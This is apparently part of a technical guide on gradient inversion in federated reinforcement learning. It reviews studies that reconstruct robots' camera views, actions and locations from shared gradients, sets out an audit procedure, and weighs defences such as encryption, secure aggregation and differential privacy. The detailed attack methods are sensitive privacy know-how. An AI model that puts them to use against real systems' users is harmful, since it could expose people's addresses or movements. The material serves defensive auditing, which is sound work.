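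When a policy is nearly deterministic, its usual action leaves only a faint trace in the gradient. If that action has a probability of 0.998 and the other two have 0.001 each, taking it at an advantage of 1 gives derivatives of −0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, which a little noise would hide. Taking one of the rare actions instead gives a derivative of −0.999 for that action. Unusual behaviour is therefore easier to detect than routine behaviour at the same advantage.

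The delivery robot's choice between two routes is a special case because both derivatives have the same absolute size. With probabilities (0.7, 0.3), the derivatives (−0.3, 0.3) could mean that the robot took the first route with an advantage of 1 or the second with an advantage of about −0.43. The critic's gradient can distinguish these cases because its sign usually shows whether the result was better or worse than expected. That sign can mislead if the agent first subtracts the average advantage of a group of steps. An eavesdropper on a system like Tun and colleagues' would not see the critic's gradient, because those robots send only their actors.

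If the eavesdropper also knows the probabilities, they can calculate the advantage. For example, if the derivatives are (1.0, −1.4, 0.4), twice the values above, the advantage was 2. Li, Ding and Zhao do this for a simpler policy-gradient method that uses the return, the discounted total of later rewards, instead of the advantage. They first reconstruct the probabilities and subtract the effect of the entropy bonus, then find the action and return that would produce what remains.

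Bhujel and colleagues' theorem covers both PPO and A2C, another common actor-critic method. PPO's limit on policy changes does not affect the first gradient an agent computes from the shared model. The agent must also send a separate gradient for each step for the pattern to be reliable, since averaging can erase it. Suppose the agent visits the same state twice, with the probabilities above, and takes the first action once and the second action once, each with an advantage of 1. The average gradient is (0, −0.2, 0.2). The entry for the first action is zero, and the entry for the third action, which the agent never took, is as large in magnitude as the entry for the second.

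### What a sequence of gradients adds

Consecutive gradients from the same robot describe neighbouring moments, so each can help to interpret the others. Bhujel and colleagues measure this by the uncertainty, or entropy H, that remains about the state. If g₁, …, g_t are the gradients up to step t, the earlier ones reduce the uncertainty about the state s_t by

$$H(s_t\mid g_t)-H(s_t\mid g_1,\dots,g_t)\ \ge\ 0.$$

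This can't be negative because an eavesdropper can always ignore the earlier gradients. For the same reason, the lowest achievable average error in reconstructing the state can't rise as more gradients become available.

Suppose the current gradient fits two street junctions equally well, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the previous gradient places the robot on a street from which it reaches the first junction nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits remain. The inequality holds on average over all possible sequences, but a particular earlier gradient can make the eavesdropper less certain, for instance by casting doubt on an answer that had seemed obvious.

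If the current gradient already reveals a state exactly, as in the linear example, earlier gradients add no information about it. Bhujel and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from earlier gradients when each action depends only on the current state and each advantage only on the next reward and state. The gain equals the information that the earlier gradients contain about the current state, minus the information they share with the current gradient. Many agents calculate advantages from several later rewards, so the formula is not exact for them, but the inequality still holds.

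An eavesdropper who also records later gradients may be able to resolve the ambiguity between reward and next state. In the linear example, the first gradient reveals only the target, 0.4. If the next gradient comes from the following step and the same shared model, its ratio reveals the next state. If that state is (0, 1), its value is 1, so the reward must have been 0.4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5.

An attack does not necessarily use all the information available to it. Bhujel and colleagues' attack reconstructed images much better from eight consecutive gradients than from one, but in a test against PPO it did slightly worse with sixteen than with eight.

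An average of gradients contains no more information than the separate gradients, because anyone who has them can calculate the average. An agent that sends one average for a whole trip therefore reveals no more about that trip than one that sends a gradient after every step.

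## Measuring how much a system leaks

A coalition that misjudges how much its system leaks may abandon a useful project or expose private data. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient data through the local models' weights, and the pilot was not extended. A coalition can estimate this risk by attacking its own updates and measuring what it recovers.

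Researchers have done this for reinforcement learning in three main studies. Li, Ding and Zhao attacked household robots in 2023, He and Anle gave the attacker some knowledge of the environment in 2025, and Bhujel and colleagues attacked whole sequences of gradients in 2026.

### What the metrics measure

| Metric | What it measures | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average squared difference between true and reconstructed numbers | 0 |
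| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | The same error for images, in decibels (dB) | No upper limit |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Agreement in brightness, contrast and structure | 1 |
| Learned perceptual similarity (LPIPS) | Difference between the features a trained image network extracts | 0 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Overlap of two boxes, divided by the area they cover together | 1 |
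| Action accuracy | Share of actions identified correctly | 100% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

At a PSNR of 20 dB, the MSE is 0.01, so a pixel is typically off by a tenth of the brightness range. Each additional 10 dB divides the MSE by ten.

These scores mean little without a baseline that uses no gradient. If a picture's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.2, a plain grey image of the right average brightness scores 14 dB. If a robot moves ahead on 60% of its steps, always guessing "move ahead" is right 60% of the time.

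A reconstruction can also score high while missing an important detail. If a person covers 0.1% of a picture and differs from the background by half the brightness range, a reconstruction that omits the person but is otherwise perfect still scores 36 dB. In the video game Seaquest, He and Anle found that an older attack reproduced the scene without the divers the player has to rescue. In a racing game, another older attack produced a high-quality picture of the wrong state.

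Coordinate errors are easier to interpret in real units. On a map 2 km wide and scaled from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.0001 is a typical error of 20 metres along each axis, small enough to narrow an address down to a few houses.

### Household robots, one transition at a time

Li, Ding and Zhao used AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. Their robot moves to get a better view of a given object, and its reward is the confidence of an object detector. It has seven possible movements. Its state consists of a colour image and a depth image, each 150 by 150 pixels, and four coordinates that define a box around the object. The researchers collected 240 samples from 120 room layouts and computed a separate gradient for each sample.

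The attack reconstructs each sample in stages. Against deep Q-learning, it first identifies the action, then searches for the box coordinates, then holds these fixed while it searches for the images, and finally calculates the Q-values. Against REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, it finds the action and the return before it reconstructs the box and the images. When the researchers instead searched for the box and the images together in the Q-learning attack, the average IoU of the box fell from over 0.9 to below 0.1.

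| Sensors | Algorithm under attack | Colour images | Depth images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | Q-learning | 21.0 dB, SSIM 0.73 | 23.2 dB, SSIM 0.81 |
| Colour and depth | REINFORCE | 17.1 dB, SSIM 0.54 | 18.6 dB, SSIM 0.58 |
| Depth only | Q-learning | None | 26.5 dB, SSIM 0.91 |
| Depth only | REINFORCE | None | 37.2 dB, SSIM 0.96 |

The attacks identified all 240 actions. For robots with both sensors, the reconstructed box was almost exact, with an IoU above 0.9999, in 174 samples under Q-learning and 238 under REINFORCE. The average error in the Q-values was below 1.1%. For a delivery robot, leaking a few exact numbers could be worse than leaking a blurred picture, because the numbers might be a customer's address.

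The results varied widely between rooms. The colour images from Q-learning had a standard deviation of 5.9 dB, and the best one reached 32.2 dB. The test favoured the attacker because each gradient came from a single transition and a newly initialised network, and gradients from a trained network may reveal less.

### Adding knowledge of the environment

He and Anle set up a federation of three agents and a server. Each agent trained on its own data and uploaded the gradient of its value function. Their attack uses that gradient, so it would not work directly on Tun and colleagues' robots, which do not share their value functions.

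The attacker sets the three penalties described in the previous section using about 3,000 transitions, or 0.3% of a training set of one million. With all three penalties at moderate strength, the attack reconstructed images from the game Pong at 46.3 dB and identified 93% of the actions. In another game, Qbert, it reached 51.3 dB and identified 89% of the actions.

Prior knowledge helped the attack when it was based on enough data. In a task with a simulated two-legged robot, the attack identified 77% of actions without a model of the environment's transitions, 88% with a model trained on 3,000 samples and 91% with one trained on the full million. A model trained on only 500 samples left action accuracy at 77% and made the error in the states almost four times as large as with no model. In the image-based games, the penalty for unlikely states also made the results worse when its estimate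 of a typical state came from 500 samples. An auditor who gives the attacker a poor prior may therefore underestimate the leak.

He and Anle also tested whether repeated attacks on the same gradient give the same answer. They started each search from ten random points, with and without the penalties, and measured how far apart the reconstructed states were:

| Environment | Average distance, without and with penalties | Silhouette score, without and with penalties | Covariance determinant, without and with penalties |
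|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.284, 0.108 | 0.32, 0.71 | 0.0512, 0.00124 |
| Seaquest | 0.264, 0.118 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.0498, 0.00113 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 0.134, 0.108 | 0.39, 0.76 | 0.0448, 0.00103 |

The silhouette score rises towards 1 as the reconstructions form tighter, more separate clusters, and the covariance determinant falls as they spread less. The penalties reduced the average distance by 62% in Breakout but only 19% in Ant. An attacker who doesn't know the true state can treat agreement among the reconstructions as a sign that they are reliable. But the penalties pull every search towards the same prior, so they could make the reconstructions agree on the wrong state.

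Batch size had a much larger effect. He and Anle computed gradients from up to ten transitions and tried to reconstruct them all:

| Transitions in the gradient | State MSE, Pong | Time, Pong | State MSE, Hopper | Time, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000008 | 44 s | 0.0000012 | 17 s |
| 3 | 0.00027 | 253 s | 0.000036 | 18 s |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 292 s | 0.000076 | 30 s |
| 8 | 0.0071 | 362 s | 0.00012 | 62 s |
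| 10 | 0.044 | 361 s | 0.00030 | 91 s |

With more than three transitions, Pong reconstructions often failed and contained mostly noise. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the errors were still fairly low at five transitions, probably because its state is a short list of numbers instead of an image.

The Pong averages are misleading about these failures. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.0010 would be a PSNR of 30 dB, which is a very good image. An audit should report how many reconstructions fail as well as the average error.

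### Reconstructing a whole trip

Bhujel and colleagues attacked a robot that navigates to a target point in AI2-THOR by moving ahead, turning left or right, or looking up or down. After each step the robot sends a gradient of 936,102 numbers, and the attacker receives these gradients in order. The attacker trains a neural network called TRACE to translate them into camera views and actions.

1. The attacker runs a copy of the shared policy in other simulated homes and records the view, action and gradient at every step.
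2. TRACE learns from these recordings to predict the views and actions from a sequence of gradients. It uses earlier gradients and its own earlier reconstructions as context.
3. The attacker feeds the victim's gradients into the trained network.

The recordings came from 108 scenes, and the tests used 12 others. Training TRACE to attack a robot trained with PPO used about 127,000 eight-step sequences and took 10.6 hours on six data-centre graphics processors.

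| Attack on the PPO robot | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Actions identified | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by gradient distance | 5.5 dB | 0.04 | 1.22 | 17% | 31 s |
| Search by gradient direction | 8.7 dB | 0.17 | 0.77 | 32% | 39 s |
| Earlier trained attack, one gradient at a time | 16.8 dB | 0.53 | 0.67 | 100% | 1.2 ms |
| TRACE | 18.8 dB | 0.63 | 0.36 | 100% | 4.5 ms |

Against A2C, TRACE reached 18.9 dB and the earlier trained attack 17.7 dB, and both again identified every action.

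Searching could still be harmful, despite the poor results of the two searches. Bhujel and colleagues adapted both from image classification and used a simplified loss, but the robot's real gradients depend on advantage values the attacker cannot see. Li, Ding and Zhao's search reached 21 dB in the same simulator, though with a different robot and an untrained network.

With a somewhat smaller version of TRACE, image quality rose from 12.9 dB for single gradients to 18.7 dB for sequences of eight and 20.3 dB for sequences of 64. But the best single-gradient attack, an earlier trained one, reached 16.8 dB, so the advantage at eight steps was only about 2 dB. The further gain at 64 steps is less certain, because LPIPS did not improve and image quality against A2C fell slightly, from 18.6 to 18.3 dB. The longest sequences also left far fewer examples to train on.

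TRACE still identified every action when the attacker had only about 4,800 sequences instead of the full set of recordings, although image quality fell to 16.3 dB. Recordings from the victim's own surroundings were more useful for the images. About 530 sequences from the test homes raised the quality from 18.8 to 20.9 dB, and about 3,000 raised it to 23.8 dB. An attacker could collect such data by buying the same robot and driving it through the same building.

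Leakage also depended on the network under attack. Images from a small vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches, reached 14.0 dB, while those from a large convolutional network reached 22.4 dB. Separately trained attackers identified about 99% of the actions for both networks. Attackers using the output layers of the standard network alone identified 99.6% of the actions, with images at 14.1 dB. A coalition therefore can't assume that another system's image scores apply to its own system, or that withholding most layers hides what the robot did.

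These tests attacked one frozen version of each policy. A live coalition changes its policy every round, so an attacker might have to retrain TRACE repeatedly or train it on many versions. The attacking network also grows with the length of the gradient, and its first layer alone had 1.9 billion weights for this fairly small policy.

### What averaging left intact

Bhujel and colleagues also averaged the stored gradients of four or eight consecutive steps. The attacker then had to reconstruct the last view in each group and the share of steps on which the robot took each action. They scored the predicted shares by adding up their absolute differences from the true shares and halving the sum, which gives 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a completely wrong one.

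| Steps averaged | Attacker's training | PSNR of the last view | Error in action shares | Error when guessing equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Single-step gradients | 17.9 dB | 0.576 | 0.428 |
| 4 | Single-step gradients, then averages | 18.0 dB | 0.457 | 0.428 |
| 4 | Averages only | 17.0 dB | 0.296 | 0.428 |
| 8 | Averages only | 16.0 dB | 0.268 | 0.304 |

An attacker trained on single steps did worse than guessing when it estimated the share of each action from averaged updates. Training it on averages made it better than guessing, though only slightly at eight steps. An audit should therefore train the attacker on the kind of update the system sends, because otherwise it might wrongly conclude that averaging hides the action shares.

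Averaging protected the views less than it protected the actions, probably because neighbouring views are similar. One step only moves the robot 25 cm or turns it or its camera by 15 degrees. However, without a baseline for images, it is unclear how much of the 16.0 dB comes from the gradient and how much from prior knowledge of what homes usually look like.

### How the assumptions differ

In all three studies, the attacker sees what the server sees, so the results apply to an eavesdropper only on an unprotected link. The other conditions differ:

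| | Li, Ding and Zhao | He and Anle | Bhujel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gradient covers | One transition | One to ten transitions | One step, or an average of four or eight |
| Network under attack | Newly initialised | Pretrained in the batch-size test | Trained, then frozen |
| Attacker's prior data | None, but assumes images are smooth | About 3,000 transitions | About 127,000 sequences in the main PPO test |
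| Work per attack | 20,000 search steps | 17 to 44 s for one transition | Milliseconds, after hours of training |

No study tested updates from many local training steps, which is what agents such as Tun and colleagues' robots send.

### After many local steps

Suppose an agent starts a round with parameters θ₀, takes M plain gradient steps with learning rate α, and ends with θ_M. An attacker who knows α and M can calculate the average gradient:

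$$\frac{\theta_0-\theta_M}{\alpha M}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}g_m.$$

Each gradient g_m comes from a slightly different model, and the attacker sees only the first and last of these models. In the linear example from the previous section, the state was (2, −1), the target was 0.4 and the first error was −0.4. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the error shrinks to −0.16. If the agent takes a second step on the same transition and then reports, the average gradient is (−0.56, 0.28) for the weights and −0.28 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still gives the exact state. But an attacker who treats the average as a single gradient calculates a target of 0.28 instead of 0.4. They have to account for both steps to get the right target.

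One way to do this is to replay all the local training for every guess, which takes a lot of computation when there are many steps. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the replay by matching the update to the average gradient of two artificial models, which the search adjusts along with the reconstructed images. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, this raised the average PSNR by 4.65 dB over an earlier method that used one model on the straight line between the first and last models.

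Their attacker knows the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the correct label of every picture. In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to these labels would be the action and return of every transition, which an eavesdropper would rarely have. PPO's limit on policy changes can also remove some transitions from the gradient after the first local step. If the optimiser is Adam, started afresh, its first step changes nearly every parameter by about the same amount, so the update reveals little more than the sign of each gradient entry.

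Sending only small adapter matrices does not necessarily prevent reconstruction either. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes attacks on adapters for vision transformers after two to eight local steps on 16 private images. Reconstruction was harder than after a single step, but one attack using an image generator improved with more local updates. These findings are relevant to federations that exchange language-model adapters, although results for text might differ.

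An attacker who can alter the model sent to an agent may recover much more. In *No More Guessing* (2026), a dishonest server prepares the model so that individual records leave separate traces in the update. The test used tabular income data, with 1,024 records per participant and several local training settings. After 30 rounds, the attack had recovered at least a quarter of the records exactly, and more than half in most settings. An outsider might be able to do the same by intercepting and changing the model on its way to an agent, but a passive eavesdropper could not.

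There is also evidence that ordinary systems leak less than early demonstrations suggested. Valadi and colleagues attacked modern image classifiers at full resolution, with one picture per gradient and known labels. Only one of the five architectures, Swin-T, gave partly recognisable reconstructions. However, their attacks started their search from random noise and, unlike TRACE, did not use a network trained on similar data. The study also did not test reinforcement learning.

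The step-by-step recovery seen with TRACE seems unlikely for a robot that trains on thousands of transitions per round. An attacker might still recover the robot's typical surroundings, the rough proportions of its actions or a few distinctive states. The existing tests don't show which of these a particular fleet exposes, so its owners have to measure it.

### Interpreting a failed attack

An attack can fail because the update does not contain enough information or because the attacker searched badly. Valadi and colleagues developed a cheap test to help distinguish these cases. The auditor knows the true data, x*, and moves in small steps towards it from random noise, x₀:

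$$x(t)=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x^*,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

At each point, the auditor compares how much the gradient mismatch falls after a step towards the truth with how much it falls after each of ten random steps of the same length. The score is the share of comparisons in which the random step reduces the mismatch more. A score near 1 means that a search starting from noise has no useful signal to follow.

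For the object detector YOLOv8-nano, the score was 0.97 when its normalisation layers used statistics from the current image, as they do in training, and the attack failed. When the layers used fixed averages, the score was 0.00 and the attack recovered faint structure. An auditor must therefore compute gradients in the same mode as the real agents. Numerical precision can also determine the result. With fixed averages, the mismatch for this detector varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole path, so the attack worked only in double precision.

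The test takes about 4,000 passes through the network, while a single attack takes about 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than a pass. Every system with a score near 1 resisted reconstruction, but so did two with scores of 0.01 and 0.09. A low score therefore suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. A high score may not rule out a trained attack, because such an attack doesn't follow a path from noise to the true data.

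### An audit procedure

A coalition can combine these methods as follows:

1. Collect real updates at the point where an eavesdropper could read them, such as behind the depot gateway. List everything in each message, and record how many transitions, local steps and robots it combines. Include the running averages of normalisation layers. With common settings and one local step, ten times the new average minus nine times the old one gives the exact average for the private batch.
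2. Decide what counts as a leak before attacking. For delivery robots, this might be an address to within 50 metres or the fact that a robot visited a certain street. Choose a metric that measures this directly, and use image scores only as a supplement.
3. Record the transitions behind a set of test updates, at sites where nobody's privacy is at stake. Cover early and late stages of training, and keep some sites out of the attacker's training data.
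4. Measure how much the attacker can guess without any updates, for example from average images, common actions and busy addresses. Then run the attack on updates from the wrong trips. Any success there comes from prior knowledge and not from the update.
5. Attack gradients from single transitions first. Try the ratio method, the last-layer rule, a search and a trained attack. If they all fail, test them on a simple network that is known to leak before concluding that the system is safe.
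6. Change one condition at a time until the test matches the real system. Add transitions, then local steps, then the real optimiser, and note when success falls to the level of guessing. Don't count on a secret batch size for protection, because Bouros and Liavas found that moderately overestimating it generally preserved or improved the reconstructions.
7. Repeat the attack with different amounts of prior data, including some from the sites themselves. Retrain any learned attack on the kind of update the system really sends.
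8. When a search fails, restart it from at least ten random points, use double precision and run the test of Valadi and colleagues.
9. Report the share of records that leaked and the worst cases, as well as the averages. If none of 240 independent records leaked, the true share could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. Steps from the same trip are not independent, so count trips instead.
10. Repeat the audit whenever the network, the optimiser or the contents of an update change. If a coalition speeds up training by reporting after every ten transitions instead of every thousand, for example, its earlier result no longer applies.

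## Protecting the updates

A coalition needs different protections against an eavesdropper on the network, a curious server and a stranger who downloads the finished policy, because each sees different things. Encrypting the link stops only the eavesdropper. Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption also hide individual updates from the server. Clipping updates and adding noise limits what anyone can learn from the shared model. None of these protections stops an intruder who manipulates a robot's environment, because the manipulation shapes the update before the robot encrypts it.

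### Encrypting the link

A robot and the coordinator open a secure connection with a key exchange, which gives them a shared secret key that neither has to send. The robot uses this key to encrypt its update and to compute an authentication tag, a short code that the coordinator checks when the update arrives. An eavesdropper sees only ciphertext, and if an interceptor changes even one bit, the tag no longer matches.

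The coordinator must also check who is connecting. An ordinary web connection proves only the server's identity, so a stranger could submit updates as an eleventh robot. The encryption must extend to the coordinator instead of ending at the depot gateway.

Encryption doesn't hide when a robot sends a message. In the first delivery example, a trip takes four minutes through an open gate, eight by the street and fourteen if the gate is shut. If the robot downloads the shared model as it leaves and reports as soon as it arrives, an eavesdropper can work out the route and the state of the gate from the time between the two messages. Robots can prevent this by reporting at fixed times.

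The size of a message can also reveal something about a robot's trips if the robot sends only the parameters that changed. The robot should then pad every message to the same length. Sending the whole actor avoids this problem, because an actor with 98,000 parameters, about the size of those in Tun and colleagues' robots, takes up about 392 kilobytes whatever the robot has experienced.

Encrypting the uploads also achieves less if the coalition publishes its shared model after every round. Because the weights add up to 1, the change in the model is exactly the combined update:

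$$\theta^{k+1}-\theta^{k}=\sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i^{k}-\theta^{k}).$$

In the one-parameter example, if ten robots each report one trip, anyone who reads the published models could work out how many robots took the street and how many found a gate shut. If nine robots miss the deadline, the change between versions is the tenth robot's own update. The coalition should therefore also encrypt the model it sends to the robots, and publish only occasional versions, if any. Someone who buys an enrolled robot may still be able to read each version from the device.

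### Traffic that an eavesdropper has recorded

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

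Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These are the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography, and many key exchanges use elliptic curves. Prince's advice is a precaution and does not confirm which algorithms are weak.

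Anyone who later breaks the key exchange that protected a recorded connection can recover its secret key, read the updates and run gradient inversion on them. Switching to a different key exchange after the connection was recorded does not protect the recording. A coalition should therefore replace its key exchange before its digital signatures, which only have to resist forgery while a connection is being set up. But if an attacker can already forge signatures, replacing both is urgent.

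A hybrid key exchange combines a post-quantum algorithm with an older one, so an attacker has to break both. The coalition should also be able to replace either algorithm without replacing its robots. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers the ability to replace algorithms a better measure of readiness than faith in any single one. Robots whose keys and algorithms are fixed in hardware may be difficult to update this way.

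How urgently the updates need protection depends on how long the data stay sensitive. A customer may live at the same address for ten years, so an update that reveals the address could still do harm in 2036. A record of which gate was shut on a given day loses its value much sooner.

### Secure aggregation

Link encryption protects updates only until they reach the coordinator, which can then read every one. Secure aggregation prevents this by having the robots add random masks to their updates, which cancel out when the coordinator sums them.

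Suppose robots A, B and C each report one trip. A took the street, B found the gate open and C found it shut, so their updates are +4, −2 and −7. Each pair agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99: 30 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 61 for B and C. In each pair, the first robot adds the number to its update and the second subtracts it from its own. All calculations wrap around at 100, as on a clock with 100 hours.

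| Robot | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 30 + 12 | 46 |
| B | −2 − 30 + 61 | 29 |
| C | −7 − 12 − 61 = −80 | 20 |

The coordinator adds 46, 29 and 20 to get 95, which stands for −5, the true sum. Because the masks are uniformly random, each robot's number alone gives no information about its update. In a real system, the robots first round their parameters to whole numbers and use a much larger range. Each pair of robots generates new masks from a shared key in every round, so the robots don't have to send them.

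The sum can still reveal a lot. Only one combination of three trips adds up to −5, so the coordinator knows that one robot took the street, one found a gate open and one found a gate shut, but not which robot did which. If A tells the coordinator its own update, the coordinator can work out that the other two add up to −9, so both took the courtyard. If B also shares its update, the coordinator learns C's exactly.

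If C loses its connection and its message never arrives, the coordinator has 46 + 29 = 75, which still contains the masks A and B share with C. The robots can prepare for this by giving one another shares of their secret keys, so that enough of them together can reconstruct C's masks. The coordinator then subtracts 12 + 61 and gets 2, the sum for A and B.

But if C's message was only late, the coordinator could now remove the masks from it and read −7. Practical protocols therefore give each robot a second, private mask. The other robots help remove either a robot's private mask or its shared masks, but never both. They should also refuse to help if too few robots have reported, since a dishonest coordinator could pretend that all but one had dropped out.

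Even correct sums can leak information if the participants change. In the example, the sum is −5 with C and 2 without it, so the difference would reveal C's −7 if A and B sent the same updates both times. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* describes work by Lam and colleagues that uses records of who took part in which rounds to split sums into individual updates. This is harder during normal training because the updates keep changing. If all ten robots report in every round, an attacker has no differences in participation to exploit.

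Secure aggregation also protects against an eavesdropper behind a gateway, as long as the masks stay on the robots. But it does not detect tampering. An interceptor can change the result from −5 to 15 by adding 20 to A's masked number, without knowing anything about A's update, so the robots still need to authenticate their messages.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the coordinator can add up updates without decrypting them. In the Paillier scheme, the public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt an update m, a robot picks a random number r and calculates

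$$c=(1+nm)\,r^{n}\bmod n^{2}.$$

With n = 15, which is far too small for real use, an update of 4 encrypts to 173 if r is 2, and an update of 3 encrypts to 154 if r is 4. The coordinator multiplies these two ciphertexts and divides by 225, keeping the remainder of 92. Anyone who knows the secret primes, 3 and 5, can decrypt 92 to get 7, the sum of the updates.

Anyone who can factor n can decrypt the messages, so Paillier depends on the same difficult problem as RSA. A coalition preparing for post-quantum cryptography therefore has to review its aggregation protocol as well as its links. It also has to review its masks if the robots agree on them through an older kind of key exchange.

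The encryption also needs much more bandwidth. If n is 2,048 bits long, each ciphertext is 512 bytes, so 98,000 parameters take up 50 megabytes instead of 0.4. Packing about 50 parameters into each ciphertext reduces this to about 1 megabyte.

Someone also has to hold the decryption key. If all the robots share one, the buyer of a single robot may be able to extract it and decrypt every other robot's update. Splitting the key among several parties avoids this, but those parties then have to cooperate in every round.

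In their main text, He and Anle say homomorphic encryption cannot fully stop their attack, but in the appendix they conclude that it defends effectively without reducing performance. Their figures support the appendix's conclusion. In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the mean squared error of the reconstructed states was 0.79 with encryption, compared with about 0.000001 for an unprotected gradient from one transition. The policy's return was 93.7, close to the best in their noise tests.

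He and Anle encrypted gradients with what they call a lightweight scheme, which uses additive operations, to keep the experiment simple. An attacker without the key learns nothing useful from the ciphertext if the scheme is sound. If their attack did recover anything, the likely cause is the simplified scheme or their handling of the key, so their main text is not good evidence against homomorphic encryption in general.

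### Clipping and noise

Cryptography can't protect what the coalition deliberately releases, such as a finished policy. Differential privacy limits what that release can reveal about any one record. The robot first clips each record's gradient g, which means shortening it to a maximum length C if it is longer:

$$\bar g=g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

Clipping alone does not hide the data. An eavesdropper recovered the state (2, −1) from the earlier gradient (−0.8, 0.4, −0.4) by dividing the first two numbers by the third. Clipped to a length of 0.5, the gradient becomes about (−0.41, 0.20, −0.20), and the same division still gives the state. The robot therefore also adds random noise to every number. If the noise is (0.3, −0.6, 0.5), the division gives about (−0.4, −1.3) instead.

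A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

If we ignore the small δ, an observer who initially thinks the record is as likely to be in the data as not can become at most 73% certain when ε is 1. The limit rises to 99.3% when ε is 5 and 99.995% when ε is 10. A large ε therefore guarantees little privacy, even if every known attack fails.

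For ε below 1, a standard formula gives a sufficient standard deviation for Gaussian noise, which the robot adds to the sum of the clipped gradients:

$$s=\frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε just under 1, s is about 4.8C. In a model with 98,000 parameters, the noise vector is about 1,500 times as long as one clipped gradient. An agent that combines thousands of records per update can tolerate this noise much better than one that reports every step. Smaller updates, such as adapter matrices, also help because fewer numbers need noise. Tighter calculations reduce the required noise somewhat.

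Clipping can also change what the robot learns. When the delivery robot takes each route half the time and finds the gate shut at rate x, its average gradient is 1 − 2.5x. With clipping at 4, a shut gate contributes −4 instead of −7, and the average becomes 1 − x. If the gate is shut half the time, the street is the better route, but the clipped gradient still pushes the robot towards the courtyard. Clipping makes an intruder's work harder, but it also slows the robot's response when builders really have closed the gate.

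Who the noise protects against depends on where it is added. If the coordinator adds it after combining the updates, the coordinator still sees the original updates. If each of ten robots adds enough noise to protect its own update, the shared model ends up with about 3.2 times as much noise for the same ε. Secure aggregation avoids most of this extra noise. The coordinator sees only the sum of the updates, so each robot can add a fraction of the noise as long as the sum contains enough. The robots should add slightly more than their share in case some drop out or reveal their own noise.

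### Protecting a transition or a whole trip

The differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If a robot protects each transition with ε = 0.1, an observer's certainty is limited to 52.5%. For a trip of 50 transitions, the same guarantee weakens to ε = 5, which raises that limit to 99.3%, and δ also increases.

One transition can reveal another from the same trip. If a robot finds the gate shut, its next transition is the long way round, so hiding the first achieves little if the second still shows the detour. The robot should therefore add the gradients from a whole trip and clip the total, so the guarantee covers the entire trajectory. Bhujel and colleagues similarly call for privacy mechanisms that set one budget for a whole trajectory instead of treating each gradient separately.

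Even this doesn't fully protect a customer who receives a parcel every week, because each delivery is a separate trip. If each of 200 rounds uses ε = 0.1 for that customer's data, simple addition gives a total ε of 20. A tighter standard formula gives about 9 but adds 10⁻⁵ to δ. The total for a single trip doesn't grow this way if the robot uses the trip in only one round and then discards it. However, a private critic trained on that trip or a store of old transitions can carry the trip's influence into later updates.

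### Tests of noise, pruning and quantisation

He and Anle added Gaussian noise to value-function gradients and measured both the attack and the resulting policy. In Hopper, they found:

| Noise variance | Policy's return | Actions recovered | State error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 | 81% | 0.000001 |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 | 78% | 0.00012 |
| 0.001 | 73.5 | 63% | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 35 | 10% | 0.21 |
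| 0.1 | 20.3 | 2% | 0.29 |

None of these settings protected the actions well without ruining the policy. A variance of 0.001 reduced the return by almost a quarter, and the attack could still recover 63% of the actions. At 0.01, the attack mostly failed, but the return was little more than a third of its highest value. The two other simulated robots showed the same pattern. Values between 0.001 and 0.01 might offer a better compromise, but He and Anle did not test any.

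They report neither a clipping length nor an ε, so these variances do not correspond to any stated privacy guarantee. They also tested Laplace noise, another common kind, and got nearly the same results. But their formula for it gives four times the variance of the Gaussian noise, so the comparison may be less even than they intended.

Quantisation, which rounds each number to one of a few possible values, also reduced performance. In Hopper, the return was 70.3 with 8 bits per number and 34.6 with 4 bits, and the errors in the reconstructed states were 0.038 and 0.21 respectively. In Pong, the score fell from 20.3 with encryption to 4.3 with 8 bits and −17.4 with 4 bits.

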